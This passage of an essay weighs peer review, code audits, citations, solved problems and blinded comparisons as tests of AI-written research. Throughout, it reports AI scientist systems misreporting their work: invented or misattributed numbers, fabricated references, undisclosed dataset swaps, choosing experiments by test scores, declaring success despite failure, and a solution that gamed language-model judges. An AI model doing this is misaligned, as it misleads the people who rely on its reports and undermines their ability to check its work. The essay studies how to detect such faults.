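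The best reply to these concerns is that reviewing can improve too. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that it can, but only if developers change what they build. Most AI reviewing tools imitate human reviews or predict human scores, which adds more scores but no checking. Verification-first reviewing would instead use AI to test a paper's claims, for example by auditing its code, and to produce evidence that people can inspect.

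Their argument rests on a simple model. Reviewers can check only so many claims, and they judge the rest by appearances. If claims arrive twice as fast as reviewers can check them, reviewers check half. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

*correlation = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)² × r)*

where *q* is the share of claims that reviewers check and *r* is how much the errors in judging by appearances vary, relative to how much papers vary in true value. With *r* = 1, the correlation is 1 if reviewers check everything, 0.89 if they check half and 0.74 if they check a tenth. (The formula treats every score as a blend of checking and guessing. If reviewers instead checked half of the papers fully and the others not at all, the correlation would be about 0.82.)

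The scores therefore lose their value rather slowly, but authors' incentives can change much sooner. As checking becomes rarer, authors gain more from effort spent on appearances, and at some point a purely self-interested author would put no effort into being right. You et al. infer that a venue can keep its prestige for some time after the reasons for that prestige have gone. They also call the collapse a "mathematical inevitability", but this holds only if checking capacity stays fixed while AI multiplies the number of claims. AI could also multiply the checking, as they recommend, and the outcome depends on which grows faster.

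Others believe that AI reviewing is already good enough to help. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better by every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that one AI model had judged another's reviews, which is a poor test if models tend to make similar judgments. Former editors judged the reviews too, but in Li's view they had not read the papers closely enough to assess the depth of the criticism. When AAAI gave authors an AI review alongside the human ones in 2026, they preferred the AI review on six of nine criteria but found it more prone to technical errors and to overemphasizing minor points.

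Even if King and Worthington are right, a review can be full of useful comments and still end in a verdict that is easy to game. Better comments would help authors improve their papers, but for acceptance to regain its value as evidence, committees would have to get better at rejecting papers that only look good, including those written by systems that had practised on the same reviewing tools. An acceptance in 2028 would then be stronger evidence than one in 2026, so a forecaster still couldn't treat the two as equal.

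In 2026, NeurIPS began an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers who volunteer to work unaided, with free use of a language model, or with a structured form of help. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which kind of help, if any, the reviewer had. This should show whether AI assistance produces better reviews. To test whether it also makes a committee harder to fool, the organisers would need to include papers tuned to win approval.

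## Would replication and code audits be a better test?

Even reviewers who aren't fooled by good prose read only the manuscript, whereas an auditor checks whether its numbers and descriptions match the underlying artifacts. Audits of AI-written papers have found much that a reader would miss, so acceptance is better evidence when the paper has also been audited. It is less clear that an audit could replace acceptance as a milestone, because a paper can be accurate and still be worthless.

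### Three ways to check a result

People use "replication" for several kinds of check, and each catches different faults.

Rerunning the submitted code and comparing its output with the numbers in the paper catches numbers that the system invented, miscopied or took from another version of the program. It does not catch mistakes in the code itself. For example, a program that trains on its test data will produce the same inflated score when rerun.

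Comparing the paper with its code and logs catches methods described in the paper but missing from the code, baselines that never ran, and datasets that were cut down without disclosure. The logs matter as much as the code because the final code usually has no record of the runs that the system discarded.

To redo a study, another team writes its own code from the paper's description and, ideally, tests the idea on new data. This can expose a result that depends on a bug, a lucky random seed or a quirk of one dataset, even if the paper describes its code accurately. But it is the slowest check, and a failed replication is hard to interpret because the second team may have made a mistake.

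| Fault | Rerunning the code | Comparing paper with code and logs | Redoing the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or miscopied number | Catches it | Catches it | Usually catches it |
| Paper describes a different method from the code | Misses it | Catches it | Sometimes catches it |
| Program trains on its test data | Misses it | Catches it if the auditor reads the code closely | Usually catches it |
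| Paper reports the luckiest of many runs | Misses it | Catches it only with full logs | Usually catches it |
| Result is correct but trivial | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

### One wrong number

A paper written by the second version of The AI Scientist shows how an auditor can find what a reviewer can't. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) had several AI scientist systems work on Prism, the problem of how best to distribute language models across a set of graphics processors. Higher scores are better, and human experts' published solution scores 21.89.

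One of The AI Scientist's papers reported a score of 25.39. A reviewer would have had no reason to doubt this score, since it beats the experts but is below the 26.26 that the best AI solutions reach. When Meng and colleagues reran the submitted program, it scored 22.79.

The logs showed that the other number, 25.39, was a real result from an ablation. The language model that wrote the paper had summaries of every stage of the experiments, and it mistakenly attributed the ablation's score to the method in the paper, which was a different program. The system's true lead over the human experts was 0.9 points, but the paper made it look like 3.5. If anything, the ablation's better score suggests that the removed component was hurting performance.

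Meng and colleagues reran 12 of the system's papers. Seven failed the check, four of them because of this kind of mix-up. One of those four reported a worse score than its code achieved, so carelessness probably explains part of the pattern.

### What auditors found in The AI Scientist

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) reported the earliest independent test, on the first version of the system, in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked the system to find ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They supplied two ideas and the system added ten. It classed all twelve as novel, although several were well known.

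Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system couldn't fix. It wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper claimed energy savings because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had gone up.

Another experiment shows why rerunning the code is not enough. Cross-validation tests a model several times, holding back a different part of the data each time. The system was supposed to test whether fewer rounds would be enough by trying two, three, four and five, but its code used two throughout. It also never reran the standard method for comparison. The energy-saving method came out ahead, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because such a method can't improve performance. Running the code again would have repeated the mistake. An expert might have become suspicious on reading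 the paper, but would have had to read the code to see what had gone wrong.

The system's automated reviewer correctly recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it missed their most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that a conference had accepted.

These failure rates are out of date. Beel and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and tried only one topic and one small dataset. *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, published in final form in October 2026, examines the second version of The AI Scientist and a rival, Agent Laboratory, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and running many experiments but reporting the ones that did best on the test data.

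The researchers invented a task that could not have been in any model's training data, in which a program sorts sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. To check for leakage, they corrupted 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method without access to those labels could score no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs, but the researchers found no sign that it had accessed the test data. In the suspicious runs, it had often replaced the data with a smaller or synthetic set, and the finished papers sometimes did not mention this.

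The most worrying result is evidence that the systems use test scores to choose which experiment to report. The researchers gave each system five candidate projects and swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist picked this candidate in 49% of trials with swapped scores and in none with the original scores. Agent Laboratory picked it in 10% and 1%, respectively. Researchers are supposed to set test data aside until the end, because the best of many test scores is partly due to luck. Rerunning the chosen program can't reveal this fault, because it will get the same lucky score on the same data.

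Half of the projects given to the study's language-model auditor had one of the four faults, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The auditor was right in 53.7% of cases when it had only the manuscript and in 81.5% when it had the code and logs.

The published accuracy and F1 scores also allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. A sound project was about four times as likely as a faulty one to pass the audit when the artifacts were available, but only 1.1 times as likely when the audit used the manuscript alone. The first ratio is higher than the 2.8 for a NeurIPS acceptance, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the audit tests for four specific faults and acceptance is evidence of whether another committee would like the paper. The test set is also artificial, because the researchers planted some faults that the systems rarely produced on their own.

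### Scores with and without the artifacts

Later systems write much better papers. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three general-purpose coding agents short guidelines and let them do everything from the idea to the finished paper. This set-up, called ResearchArena, produced 117 papers on 13 computer science topics, at about $9 per paper.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was given only the manuscripts, gave papers by Anthropic's Claude Code an average score of 5.45. Human submissions to ICLR 2025 averaged 5.42 after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate. On this evidence, a cheap agent already writes papers as good as the average human submission.

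Zhang and colleagues then had all three agents review every paper with access to the code and logs, and the scores fell. Two of the researchers also inspected each paper together and checked it against its artifacts.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with artifacts | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or settings in the paper contradict the artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
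| Invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Work departs from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

They group the problems into three failure modes. Fabricated results are numbers or settings that the artifacts contradict. Underpowered experiments are too small to support a conclusion, for example because they use only one dataset or random seed. In a plan/execution mismatch, the agent leaves out something it had planned, such as a baseline or an ablation.

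Reviewers can notice an underpowered experiment from the manuscript alone, and Codex openly described many of its papers as pilot studies. But reviewers need the artifacts to notice fabrication. When they saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code scored about half a point higher than Codex, even though its papers contradicted their own artifacts six times as often. When they also saw the artifacts, the lead shrank to less than a tenth of a point. A developer who chose between these agents by review scores would have picked the one that misreported its work more often.

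The fall in scores is hard to interpret because the reviewers changed along with the material, so some of the drop may come from stricter reviewers. Nobody reviewed the human papers with their artifacts, which might have lowered their scores too. The apparent tie with human authors also means little, because the Stanford reviewer scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher.

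Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers meets the standard of a leading conference. They also tested Codex with eight much more powerful processors on some of the topics. Its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, so a lack of computing power was probably not the main problem.

### What expert readers can and can't catch

*MLReplicate* provides some evidence about human experts, although it involves less replication than its name suggests. The researchers reduced eight award-winning ICML papers to short specifications, which included the key findings, and had six AI scientist systems write papers from them. They asked the systems for plausible research based on partial information, not an exact reconstruction.

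The automated reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 papers, and the experts flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations of those ten. The experts knew AI had written the papers, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary reviewers.

Even so, reviewers seem to have missed a lot. One of the systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running any experiments, so any experimental results it reports must be invented. Reviewers flagged its papers in only 33% of evaluations, the lowest rate of the four systems whose papers reached them. The sample is tiny, and some of the papers may not have reported any experiments. But an auditor who asked for the logs would quickly have found out whether any reported results were invented.

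### Building the evidence into the paper

Asking an AI scientist system whether its experiment worked doesn't help much. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes how developers tried four research ideas with their own agents. Three failed, and the paper lists agents declaring success despite obvious failures as a recurring problem. Liu and colleagues cite a benchmark that puts such systems in situations designed to tempt them into misconduct, where 34.2% of 231 runs ended in failure or flawed work.

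Meng and colleagues' answer is a standard they call chain-of-evidence, which requires every claim in a paper to lead back to a recorded source. They distinguish four kinds of claim:

- A citation must point to a real work that supports what the paper attributes to it.
- A number must match a recorded output, such as a line in an experiment's log.
- A description of a method must match the code.
- A conclusion must follow from other claims that have already met the standard.

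Their own system, ScientistOne, checks claims against their sources as it prepares a paper. It starts with a plain outline in which each factual claim has a tag naming its source, such as a log line or an entry in a score file. A program checks that each source exists and that the main scores match. A language model then looks for problems the program can't detect, including exaggeration and unfair baselines, and the system rewrites or deletes the claims that fail. The system then writes the paper and checks the finished text against the sources again, because paraphrasing can make a true claim false.

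Meng and colleagues audited 15 papers from each of five systems, ScientistOne and four others, all using the same underlying language model. They could rerun only 12 per system for the score check, because one task's score depends on hardware speed.

| System | Reported score matches a rerun | Code breaks the task's rules | Invented references | Paper matches the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, second version | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
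| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

DeepScientist's results are a good argument for using more than one check. Its scores were almost always reproducible, but a fifth of its references didn't exist and two thirds of its papers misdescribed their code.

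ScientistOne's clean record is less impressive than it looks because its developers designed both the system and the audit around the same standard. The other systems were also at a disadvantage. Several of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because helper files were missing. Its three invented references were all the same entry from a human-compiled list, which gave a real paper the wrong title. The AI Scientist was built for training machine learning models, and Meng and colleagues had to rewrite many of its instructions. They advise against comparing it with the others on rule-breaking or on the match between paper and code.

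The automated reviewer ScholarPeer also scored all 75 papers. On a scale from 1 to 4, the five systems' averages ranged from 2.5 to 3.1 for clarity and from 1.1 to 2.3 for soundness. All five write better than they do research, and their clarity scores barely distinguish them, with The AI Scientist at 3.1 and ScientistOne at 3.0. ScholarPeer most often flagged missing comparisons with published methods and a lack of tests on complete systems. A reviewer who knows what a good experiment looks like can see both problems in the manuscript, so an audit can't replace that reviewer.

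The chain-of-evidence is also better for checking numbers than for checking descriptions. ScholarPeer gave three ScientistOne papers on the same task overall scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues attribute the low scores to inflated phrases such as "near-optimal", which can't be checked against any log entry.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the paper with a package that AI agents can run. The package would contain the reasoning, the code, the raw outputs behind each claim and a map of failed attempts. The map would show auditors how many variants a system tried before it found one that worked. It would not reveal whole projects that the developers never submitted, so auditors would still lack a full count of attempts.

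### What a passed audit leaves open

A trivial result can replicate perfectly. If a system changes one setting, measures a tiny improvement and reports it accurately, the paper will pass all three kinds of check. Developers who wanted a perfect audit record would have good reason to choose safe, dull projects. Unlike auditors, conference reviewers judge whether a question was worth asking, although they do so inconsistently.

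An audit is therefore more useful as a veto than as a score. If a paper fails because its numbers are invented, its acceptance is almost no evidence in the system's favor. If the paper passes, its acceptance means roughly what people already assumed.

Automated audits can also become targets, as Goodhart's law suggests. Google's ScientistTwo already has agents that correct such faults before the audit, which helps explain its perfect record. This isn't necessarily bad, because a system designed to avoid invented references will end up citing real works, and the only honest way to pass a rerun is to report the number the code produces.

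Checks that rely on a language model's opinion are easier to game. In one of Meng and colleagues' tasks, a program has to arrange a table so that a language model can process it quickly. One AI-Researcher solution got a high score by moving values into the wrong columns, which ruins the data. The judges flagged it as a violation, but when DeepScientist used the same trick in one run, only two of five judges objected, so that solution counted as clean. A system that practised against such judges would presumably find more tricks.

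Logs can also be altered. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* created test cases for its auditor by inserting faults into finished projects and editing the logs to match. A dishonest developer could edit logs to hide real faults. A venue could guard against this by running the system on its own computers, or by having an outside party record the logs as the system works.

### Who would do the checking

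Audits require time from people who have little to spare. Zhang and colleagues needed two researchers for each of their 117 papers, and Meng and colleagues had people confirm every fault that the automated checks flagged in scores, rule-breaking and references. Such confirmation is hard to avoid. The figures in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* imply that its auditor caught about 79% of faulty projects and wrongly flagged about 16% of sound ones. If one project in ten were faulty, roughly two thirds of the projects it flagged would be sound.

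The time and money needed depend heavily on the kind of check. Rerunning a small experiment takes little more than computing time, and AI agents can do much of the work. CORE-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Clark cites, measures how well they do this for published papers. PaperBench sets the harder task of replicating 20 ICML papers from scratch. As agents get better at both, the shortage of auditors should ease. But rerunning the training of a large model can cost as much as the original work, and redoing a study properly may take another team as long as it took the first.

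Venues would therefore have to choose what to check. Liu and colleagues suggest a replication market, in which authors state their most important claims and say how to test them. Outsiders would earn rewards for confirming a claim, refuting it or documenting a correction. Forecasters would bet on which claims are likely to fail, and the venue would spend its replication budget on those claims. This could work well for claims with a clear test, but it would also favour them over difficult ideas that nobody can settle quickly, a risk Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

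Auditing a random sample of accepted papers would take less work than auditing all of them. It would not establish whether a given paper is sound, but it would estimate each system's error rate, which is more useful to a forecaster.

### The missing human baseline

None of these audits included human papers, although *The More You Automate, the Less You See* notes that the four faults it describes have all long existed in human research, and Meng and colleagues say their standard applies to human authors too. Researchers never try to replicate most human papers, and many of those papers lack the code needed for a rerun.

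How often human papers contradict their own code matters for the claim that AI systems do research of comparable quality to people's. If the human rate were 5%, Claude Code's 31% would be damning. If it were 25%, Claude Code would be close to normal practice and Codex would be far better than normal. Kimi Code's 77% would be alarming at any plausible human rate.

An auditor could get a rough baseline by running the same checks on human papers with public code. Researchers who publish their code are probably more careful than average, so this sample would make human work look somewhat better than it typically is. Beel and colleagues point out that an AI system can record every step of its work, including abandoned runs, which human researchers rarely do. Complete logs would give an auditor many more chances to find fault with the AI system's work, so a fair comparison would have to ignore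 whatever only the AI system had recorded.

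## Would citations, later use and solved problems be a better test?

An audit can show that a result is real, but not that anybody needed it. One way to find out is to see whether other researchers later cite the paper, build on its method or run its code. These choices reflect their judgement of the paper, and for human-written papers there is enough data to compare that judgement with the reviewers' original assessments.

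### How well reviews predict citations

Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, the chairs who ran it, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), returned to that year's papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They compared the reviewers' average score for each of the 414 accepted papers with its citations, on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at identifying strong ones. Even so, one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

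Part of this gap is expected, because accepted papers nearly all have good scores and the remaining differences are small and noisy. The main score also wasn't meant to forecast influence. A separate question about potential impact did slightly better, at 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing explains this, because it makes reviewers more confident and later readers more likely to cite the paper.

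Newer data look similar. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations with citations of about 0.15 for accepted ICLR papers and about 0.1 for accepted NeurIPS papers. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in citations.

*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,527 submissions to ICML 2023 for 16 months. When an author had several accepted papers, the one with the best review score averaged 25.6 citations and the one with the worst averaged 17.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Authors' own rankings predicted citations better, and the papers they ranked highest received about twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest. The most-cited paper, with 979 citations, had a lower review score than its authors' other submissions.

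The accept or reject decision is more informative than these scores suggest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, ICML had accepted 15, although it rejects most of what it receives. Acceptance itself accounts for some of this, since it makes a paper more visible. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) measured disruptiveness, roughly how far a paper redirects later work, across more than 22,000 ICLR submissions. The averages for accepted and rejected papers were almost identical (0.760 and 0.762).

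Acceptance and later influence therefore overlap only a little, and a forecaster could learn something from citations that they couldn't learn from acceptances. This doesn't show that citations measure the quality of the research.

### What a citation shows

Researchers often cite papers they have not read. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes software for checking references, recounts a study that traced copied misprints and estimated that authors take 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists without reading the original. Some cited papers don't even exist. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid references, documented the same invented citation in 16 independent papers.

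Curiosity is another reason to cite AI-written papers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, for example, cites Autoscience's announcement of Carl and Intology's technical report on Zochi as examples of AI scientist systems, but doesn't use anything that Carl or Zochi found. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often researchers cite AI-written papers for their results. Such a count would be especially hard to make for Sakana AI's workshop paper, because the team withdrew it and anyone who wants to mention it can cite the *Nature* article about the system instead.

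Semantic Scholar tries to separate use from mention by counting "influential citations", those that engage significantly with the cited work. *APRES* (2026), which presents a system for revising papers, uses this count to filter out passing mentions. The filter would help but would not be enough, because an essay on machine authorship could discuss an AI-written paper at length without relying on its findings. Somebody would have to read the citing papers and check whether they use the method, compare against it or depend on the result. This would probably take a few days for the handful of AI-written papers that venues have accepted so far.

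### A market on a hundred citations

A Manifold market from around August 2024, when Sakana AI released the first version of The AI Scientist, shows how poorly a citation threshold can work as a test. The market would resolve Yes only if a peer-reviewed journal published a paper with an AI as its only author and other peer-reviewed journal papers cited it 100 times by the end of 2025. Traders at one point put the chance at 5%.

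Most of the difficulty was unrelated to research ability. The sole-author rule conflicted with the same bans as the conference questions, and the journal rule excluded the conferences and workshops that were accepting AI-written papers. An AI system also had only about 16 months to write the paper, publish it in a journal and gather the citations, and the citing papers had to be published in journals too.

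Su and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how human authors would have done. Sixteen months after their starting date, the median ICML submission had 4 citations. Among the papers that authors ranked as their best, only 4.2% had more than 100, and that count included citations from outside journals. A good human researcher would almost certainly have failed this test, so a No provides almost no evidence about AI.

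A Yes would have been hard to interpret for the opposite reason, because a hundred citations might mean only that the paper was famous. The first journal paper with a machine as sole author would attract a lot of comment, much of which would cite it. One trader asked a buyer of Yes shares whether they were counting on a publicity stunt in a scam journal, with citations driven by scandal. The buyer denied it, but expected a laboratory to leave its staff off the author list to show off its AI.

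### Predicted citations and machine citations

Citations take years to accumulate, but forecasters usually need an answer within months. Hoepner and colleagues propose using predicted citations to evaluate AI-generated research. Their model predicts citations from a paper's title and abstract, and on papers about language processing its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the actual counts.

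Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, trained an automated reviewer with citation counts as the reward. They tested it on the 1,000 most-cited papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with citations, compared with 0.49 for human reviewers. The human figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, in which reviewers gave almost the same average score to the most-cited tenth of these papers (5.3) as to the least-cited tenth (5.1).

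Citations are attractive as a test because they reflect what researchers have done with a paper. Such a prediction is made before researchers have done anything with it, so even a good one lacks this advantage. The score comes from another automated reviewer, and developers could train a writing system to score well with it, just as they can with the others.

Real citations are also becoming easier for machines to influence. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) found that papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing got more citations in their first year, after allowing for differences between authors, disciplines and journals. This is a correlation, and researchers who use AI heavily may differ in other ways that affect citations.

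*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which papers language models choose to cite. Eleven models were each shown random sets of 30 real papers, with invented author names and no citation counts, and could cite at most ten. The models tended to favor the same papers. The most-cited tenth of papers received 23–30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference, though one of them did most of the choosing. A system that learned the models' preferences could attract citations from all of them at once.

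The researchers then added the models' own papers to the pool, round after round. By the end, the real papers received 15.6% of citations (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). Only 120 of the 1,440 papers in the pool, or about 8%, were real, so the models still cited them nearly twice as often as chance would predict. AI-written papers received most of the citations because there were so many of them, which could happen outside the laboratory too.

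AI-written papers have already cited one another in mathematics, in a relatively benign form. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four of the papers cite another paper in the release, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The proof of a version of Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two further results from the same batch. When a proof depends on an earlier theorem, the citation reflects actual use, which most citations do not. But all of these papers came from one developer on one day, so the citations don't show whether anyone else found the work useful.

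### Adoption

Using a method takes more effort than citing it. *SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects several measures of later use, including patent references, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and downloads of datasets and models. Stars and downloads arrive much faster than citations, but they take almost no effort, and a famous project attracts plenty of both.

Stronger evidence would come from people who put a method into production code and keep it there, because they lose something if it doesn't work. A recent case comes close. In November 2026, OpenAI announced on its *Research* page that an autonomous pipeline had found and validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and generated patches for them. Each flaw could let someone with ordinary access to a computer gain greater control of it.

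A generated patch is only a submission. It is adopted when the kernel's maintainers merge it and leave it in. As a group, the maintainers don't work for the AI system's developer, and they have to deal with any problems the patch causes. The number of patches merged would be a much better figure than 948, and better evidence than a company's use of its own system's output, since a company has other reasons to show confidence in its product. Finding and fixing flaws is closer to engineering than to writing a research paper, but developers could also report who uses the methods in AI-written papers, for what, and whether they still do six months later.

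However, lack of adoption is weak evidence against a paper, because most good papers by human researchers never reach production code, and some fields have no production code.

### Problems that people had already posed

Judging a system by the problems it solves avoids much of the wait for citations. If mathematicians have wanted an answer for decades, they already know the question matters.

In 1991, Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture, which is roughly that waves can't stay extremely focused, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to Yang Liang's 2026 report for DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, OpenAI had a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, the next day. The result also settles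 two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. Mathematicians had not proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions until 2025.

This is far stronger evidence of research ability than any acceptance so far. A system that can't do research-level mathematics has almost no chance of producing a valid proof of a conjecture that had stood for 35 years. Unreported failures also weaken this evidence much less than they weaken an acceptance, because a wrong proof won't pass Lean's check by chance. Even a thousand failed attempts would only add to the cost of the proof, without making it less correct.

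No venue had to accept the paper first. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Peer reviewers may still help with making sense of manuscripts, even when they have no errors left to find.

Solving a posed problem is good evidence only if, among other conditions, the problem is still open. Live in the Future (2026) describes how an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print. Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, and Bloom co-signed the paper explaining the result.

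People also have to check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. Lean verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, so a proof of a subtly easier statement would also pass. Four days after OpenAI's 6 October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The check is easiest when the formal statement is short, as it is for the result on the zeta function, which is stated in nine lines using a standard definition.

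A correct proof doesn't establish where its ideas came from. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down, resolving a problem that, as Quanta Magazine reported, had carried a $1 million prize since 2000. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the proof after learning of a method he and a colleague were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American. The theorem is true either way, but the dispute affects how much credit the system deserves.

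Failures still matter for estimating how often a system succeeds. The day after the October release, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that "we know nothing about the failure rate". Leech and colleagues put the number of problems OpenAI had tried at about 4,000. If that is right, the model's 372 results represent progress on about 9% of the problems. Of those results, 63% were full solutions, so the model completely solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Even a low success rate is remarkable on problems that human experts had failed to solve.

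In First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, experts set ten research problems whose answers they already knew. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presents the company's attempts at all ten. Because the list was fixed and OpenAI published every attempt, outsiders can work out a success rate without relying on the company's account of what it tried.

### Why this is hard to copy in machine learning

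Marcus also warned that success in a field where a computer can check the answers might not carry over to other fields. The models' abilities may well be more general than he fears. OpenAI described the model behind the Erdős result as a general-purpose one, without special training for mathematics. Even so, the same kind of evidence is harder to get in other fields. OpenAI's October announcement included a result in theoretical physics alongside the local smoothing proof, and OpenAI had to rely on human experts to review the physics result.

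Most AI scientist systems write papers in empirical machine learning, which has few problems of the kind Sogge posed. Authors choose their own questions and can change them after seeing the results. They usually conclude that a method helps somewhat on certain datasets, with certain settings and compared with certain other methods. A different dataset or a better-tuned competing method might reverse that conclusion, so no program can certify it, and repeating the experiment only adds evidence.

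The nearest equivalent is a numerical target set in advance, such as training a model to a given standard in half the time. Outsiders can rerun the code and check whether it meets the target. Some targets matter a lot to the people who pay for the computing. But a system can meet a target by exploiting a quirk of the task, like the program that put table values in the wrong columns, and a real improvement on one task may not help with another.

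Fixed targets and posed problems also don't test whether a system can choose a good question, which is one of the harder parts of research. A system could be very good at answering questions and still need people to supply them. Sogge had to see that local smoothing was worth asking about, and other mathematicians took years to work out how much depended on it. Machine learning researchers make smaller choices like this every week, with no list of famous conjectures to pick from.

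## Would blinded comparison with human researchers be a better test?

Machine learning has few famous open problems on which to test an AI system, but the system can be compared with the field's many researchers. In a blinded comparison, people and AI systems get the same question, time and computing budget, and experts judge the results without knowing who or what produced them. Conference review is also blind, but it controls almost none of the other conditions.

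### What the design controls

An AI system's paper can get into a conference because the topic was easy, because its developers spent far more on computing than the competing authors, or because they submitted twenty papers. The organisers of a comparison can rule out these explanations. If both sides work on the same question with the same resources, neither the topic nor the spending can account for a difference in scores. If the organisers fix the number of attempts beforehand and have all of them judged, they can report successes as a share of all attempts.

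The researchers running a blinded comparison also choose the judges and can give each one a mix of human and AI work, so that a lenient judge raises both averages. At a conference, a paper that happens to get lenient reviewers has a better chance of acceptance.

A comparison also produces a human score, so it shows how far the system is from what researchers manage under the same conditions. An acceptance shows only that a paper met the standard for acceptance on one occasion. The comparison's accuracy depends on how well the organisers match the two sides, and every study so far has left something unmatched.

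### Ideas before anyone tried them

The best-known trial compared research ideas rather than finished research. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers in language processing each write one idea on a choice of seven topics. For each human idea, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. All the ideas concerned prompting, the wording of instructions to a language model, because such projects need little computing.

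Humans and the AI filled in the same template, and a language model then rewrote every idea in a uniform style. One of the researchers checked by hand that the rewriting had preserved the content of the human ideas. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews. On a ten-point scale, they gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference remained significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once, or each reviewer once. The overall scores were almost equal, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas.

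The effort on the two sides was far from equal. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and entered those it ranked highest. The human participants spent an average of 5.5 hours, and 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot. On average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the trial compared the agent's best ideas with fairly ordinary ones from the researchers. But Si and colleagues reported all this, so readers can allow for it.

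The trial also gave a rough measure of what human selection adds. For a third group of ideas, one of the researchers picked the best of the agent's output by hand. Their average overall score was 5.34, about half a point higher than that of the ideas the agent picked itself. Sakana AI's workshop result includes no similar measure of the effect of its team's filtering.

### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

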